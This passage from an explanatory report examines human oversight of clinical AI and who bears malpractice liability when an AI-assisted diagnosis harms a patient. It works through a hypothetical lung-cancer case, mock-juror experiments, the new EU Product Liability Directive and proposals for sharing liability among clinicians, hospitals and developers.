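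The US and EU rules both focus on clinicians who trust AI too much, and neither mentions under-reliance. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the more common problem was that clinicians did not fully follow sound red alerts. A hospital that trained its staff only to doubt the AI could satisfy the rules and still lose much of the AI's benefit.

### Does a right to review produce review?

The best argument for these rules is that clinicians can't use their own judgement on advice they can't inspect or reject. In the CORA study, physicians nearly always resisted wrong advice when they saw no support for it in the citations. They might have resisted less often with no sources to inspect. It would also be unfair to hold clinicians accountable for advice they couldn't check. Whether someone who skips a check is negligent is a separate question for liability law.

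The objection is that people who can review advice often don't, or do it badly. For example, physicians overseeing Google's AMIE made its diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* makes a similar criticism of the Act and discusses an alternative from Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight policies, in which an institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system before using it, subject to democratic review. In medicine, a hospital would have to show that its clinicians and the AI work well together.

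Some US states put the duty on the clinician instead. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. An Illinois law passed the same year bars therapists from using AI-written treatment plans unless a licensed professional has reviewed and approved them. In California, Senate Bill 1120 (2024) requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. These laws require a clinician to review or decide, not just to have the chance to. But a clinician can approve a plan in seconds, so the laws have the same problem as sign-off on an AI-drafted note.

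Regulators could get closer to ensuring that clinicians really review AI recommendations by testing whether they do. The FDA already expects some developers to run usability tests, and EU hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use. If such tests included wrong recommendations, they could measure how often clinicians keep their own right answers when the AI disagrees and how often they accept good corrections. The tests would need to be larger than the CORA study, which had too few wrong answers to estimate precisely how often physicians resist bad advice that seems well supported.

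## When an assisted decision harms a patient: who is liable

The US and EU rules on oversight are meant to stop errors before they reach a patient. When an error gets through and the patient sues, a court must decide whether the clinician, the hospital or the AI's developer should pay. Much depends on whether the clinician or the AI was wrong, as two versions of an invented case show.

A 61-year-old woman has a chest CT scan after a car accident. In one version of this case, the hospital's AI marks a 9 mm spot in her left lung, but the radiologist takes it for a blood vessel seen end-on and reports no sign of cancer. In the other, the AI displays "no nodules found" and the radiologist agrees. In both versions, the spot is an early cancer, and it has spread by the time another doctor finds it 14 months later.

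### The AI was right and the radiologist overruled it

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A radiologist who reads a patient's scan clearly owes her a duty, but a wrong reading does not prove a breach, because careful radiologists also miss cancers. A court asks what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done in the same circumstances, which now include the AI's mark on the image.

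The radiologist's reasons therefore matter. An expert witness could more easily defend someone who followed the spot through neighbouring slices of the scan and thought it joined a vessel than someone who ignored the mark because the software often marks vessels. A one-line note of the reason, written that day, would be more convincing than the radiologist's memory two years later. The mark may also survive as evidence. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images.

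The patient also has to show that the delay caused her harm. If the cancer had already spread by the first scan, an earlier diagnosis might not have helped her, and her claim could fail even if the reading was careless.

The patient could bring two kinds of claim against the hospital. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence, but she must first prove that the employee was negligent. Under English law, a hospital also owes patients a duty of its own, which it might breach by training staff badly (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*). For this second claim, her lawyer would want to know whether the software marked so many harmless spots that radiologists had stopped looking at the marks, and how many scans the hospital expected them to read in an hour.

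The developer faces the least risk of liability in this version, because its software found the cancer. The lawyer could argue that constant false marks made the correct one easy to dismiss. But every detection aid raises some false alarms, so a court would need evidence that this one raised unusually many.

### The AI was wrong and the radiologist agreed

When software only assists, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The reason, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, is that clinicians using such a tool can still assess the case independently. So a radiologist who misses a nodule can't defend the reading just by pointing to the AI's "no nodules found". A court would still ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen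 the nodule.

That reasoning assumes that the AI doesn't affect how well clinicians read images themselves. But in the small British breast-screening study, readers using the AI missed many cancers that they could find without it. The radiologist in this case might have seen the spot if the hospital had never bought the software. This gives the patient a reason to look at how the hospital chose and monitored the AI, though it doesn't excuse the miss.

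Suppose the hospital never tested the AI on its own scans. Or suppose a software update doubled the share of small nodules the AI missed, and the hospital didn't notice because nobody compared the AI's results with later diagnoses. The patient could then argue that the hospital was negligent even if the radiologist was not. She would need records to prove it, and a hospital that never measured the AI's errors would have none, but her lawyer could argue that failing to measure them was itself negligent.

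The patient could also sue the developer, but Lawton and colleagues explain why this is unattractive in England and Wales. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but the patient has to identify and prove the defect, which takes expensive expertise. Software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product. Courts also judge a product as it was when the developer supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count as a defect. The clinician, whose employer can afford to pay, remains the easiest to sue even when the AI made the first mistake.

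### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, according to Inside Privacy. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* adds that patients gain access to evidence. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

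In the second version of the case, the patient could therefore seek the developer's records of how often its software had missed nodules of this size. One missed cancer would not prove the software defective, because no detection software finds every cancer. She would have a stronger claim if the software had performed much worse than the developer said it would. The directive would hardly help her in the first version, since the AI was right.

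Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Many hospitals will therefore go on using software that falls under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft laws. A directive doesn't by itself let a patient sue a private company, so where a state misses the deadline, patients have to rely on its old law until it passes the new one.

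CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too. A patient in Belfast may then have a better claim against a developer than a patient in London harmed by the same software. The Medical Protection Society, which represents British doctors accused of malpractice, wants the government to class AI as a product under the 1987 Act. According to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), the society warns that doctors could otherwise be held fully liable if, for example, an AI wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin. In June 2026 NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, was preparing guidance on liability for AI.

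### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, lay juries commonly decide whether a doctor was negligent, so a radiologist's liability depends partly on what ordinary people think of AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two experiments in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this. The 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the story. The percentages are the shares of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

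| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Missing an abnormality was much harder for the radiologist to defend when the AI had found it. The share of people who sided with the patient rose by 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the lung case. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, it made no clear difference to the radiologist's defence.

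Bernstein suggests that jurors are harsher because people think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". They could also have a good reason, since a radiologist who ignores a warning has less excuse than one who was never warned. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to run a version of the study in which a human colleague gives the same warning.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate made a large difference in the brain case and a much smaller one in the lung case, where it could easily be due to chance. An error rate can also mislead jurors. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It finds 18 of the bleeds and raises 18 false alarms. The radiologist's lawyer can truthfully say that half of the AI's warnings are false, and the patient's lawyer can truthfully say that the AI is right about 98% of scans. Neither figure shows whether the radiologist was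 careful. The warning raised the chance of a bleed from 2% to 50%, which is a strong reason to look again.

These results give radiologists an incentive to act on every warning. Acting on a false warning usually leads to an unnecessary test, which seldom results in a lawsuit, whereas a radiologist who overrules a correct warning may lose a lawsuit if the patient sues. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine". Radiologists would then accept more of the AI's good corrections, but also abandon more of their own correct judgements when the AI is wrong.

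### Reading the scan first

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge them. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team gave 282 people another version of the brain case. The AI flagged a bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage after receiving a drug that makes bleeding worse. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. The share was 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

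The second figure is close to the 56% found in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, so reading first seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Jurors may have valued the independent opinion, or just the effort of a second look. The radiologist was equally wrong both times, so the result shows what jurors see as careful but not whether reading first protects patients. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading also helps the radiologist's defence when the AI misses the abnormality.

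### When the AI recommends a treatment

A doctor may have good reasons to choose either of two treatments, whereas a warning about a scan is either right or wrong. Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this concern with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the US and Germany, and included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts.

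Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose had harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
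|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. When the two conflicted, following the AI seemed about as reasonable as following normal practice. This is less certain for the German physicians, because the 90% confidence interval includes a difference of up to 0.67 points in favour of following the AI, almost as large as the drop in ratings for rejecting standard advice.

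Even the lowest averages were above the midpoint of 4, so disagreeing with an AI does not necessarily defeat a doctor's defence. But participants in all these experiments answered online after reading a short scenario. They heard no witnesses or lawyers and did not discuss the case with other jurors.

### Few real cases

There are too few real cases to check these findings against. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology, and Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using simulations. Court decisions also cover only some of the disputes, since many settlements are confidential and a patient may never learn that AI was involved. The decisions can't yet show whether AI has made claims more common or more expensive.

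*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities avoided liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, developers could shift liability for their errors to doctors through contracts the doctors never negotiated. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, sees US courts moving the other way, towards holding companies responsible for the AI they design, train and deploy.

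### Blame without control

People generally deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have known it was likely. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after accidents in automated systems, blame often falls on a person who had little of either. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

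One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters where the trouble began. Early news reports mostly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that the focus on those mistakes hid the part that designers and managers played.

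Lawton and colleagues apply the same idea to medicine, warning that clinicians may become "liability sinks" who absorb legal liability for advice they can't fully understand, from systems they did not design. Public opinion may add to the problem. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In a European survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

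This argument is weak in the first version of the lung case. The radiologist looked at the spot the AI had flagged and made a judgement, and so had both control over the decision and a chance to know better.

The case for holding a hospital liable can be strong when it gives clinicians too little time to check the AI's work. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 100 scans a day that the AI has called clear, one of which shows a cancer the AI missed. Reading a scan properly takes four minutes, so reading all 100 would take nearly seven hours, but the hospital allows two. The radiologist can read 30 scans properly or skim them all. The hospital has in effect decided that some cancers will be missed, although the radiologist's name is on every report. A radiologist who accepts this schedule without complaint bears some of the blame, but whoever set it had more control over the result.

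### Why one person should answer

The usual defence of holding the clinician liable, as with signing AI-drafted notes, is that patients are safer when one professional answers for the whole decision. That professional has a reason to protest if the hospital makes checking impossible, and several organisations can't each blame the others. Suing the clinician is also simpler, and Lawton and colleagues concede that it takes less evidence than suing a developer.

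*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* gives two reasons why it matters that the clinician takes the blame, even when the employer pays the damages. A lawsuit can still harm the clinician professionally and personally, and developers who never pay for errors have little incentive to make their software safer than sales require.

The case for making a single professional answerable is therefore stronger for accountability than for compensation. A clinician can explain to the patient what happened and why, while the hospital or developer pays for harm from the part it controlled. Personal responsibility also does not reliably protect patients, as the poor edits by AMIE's overseers suggest.

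### Proposals for sharing liability

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry enough insurance, and hospitals or other organisations to be responsible for errors made by AI that they require physicians to use. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA represents physicians, so it is unsurprising that it wants others to bear the costs.

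Other proposals would spread the cost. Lawton and colleagues discuss one from the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and developers would pay into a shared insurance scheme at rates based on risk. Under enterprise liability, the organisation that runs the service would pay, so the patient would not have to prove which individual was at fault. The table applies each approach to the lung case, though the details would depend on how legislators wrote the law.

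| Approach | AI right, radiologist overruled it | AI wrong, radiologist agreed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for physicians | Radiologist may still be liable, since the AI did not cause the harm | Developer or hospital pays | May reward agreeing with the AI |
| Shared insurance | Scheme may not cover it | Scheme pays | Careless members may rely on the others to pay |
| Enterprise liability | Hospital pays | Hospital pays | Hospital may pay for flaws it could not detect |
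| Liability according to control | Radiologist pays, unless false alarms or workload explain the error | Developer pays for hidden flaws, hospital for poor monitoring or too little time | Expensive disputes over who controlled what |

A safe harbour that protected only clinicians who followed the AI could do harm by giving radiologists another reason to defer to it. Mock jurors already punish radiologists for overruling a correct warning. A better version would protect radiologists who recorded an independent reading and then a reason for their final decision, whether or not the reading and the decision agreed with the AI. Some radiologists would treat the independent reading as a formality, so the hospital would have to allow time for it and check a sample of the readings.

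Assigning liability according to control seems fairest, but it shouldn't depend on what the developer calls the product. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes a view that the developer is at fault if the clinician used the software properly, but the clinician is at fault if the software was only assisting. A developer could then avoid liability by calling its product an assistant. Lawton and colleagues note that software labelled as decision support already reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software that makes the diagnosis. Courts would do better to ask what the clinician could realistically have checked in the time available.

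Working out who controlled what is expensive, and an injured patient is badly placed to do it. Enterprise liability could solve this by having her claim compensation from the hospital, which could then recover a share from the developer. In the second version of the case, the hospital would pay her and the radiologist would explain the missed spot. If tests showed that a software update had made the AI worse, the developer would reimburse the hospital for part of the payment. The hospital would need to secure a right to reimbursement when it buys the software, because a developer's contract may exclude it.
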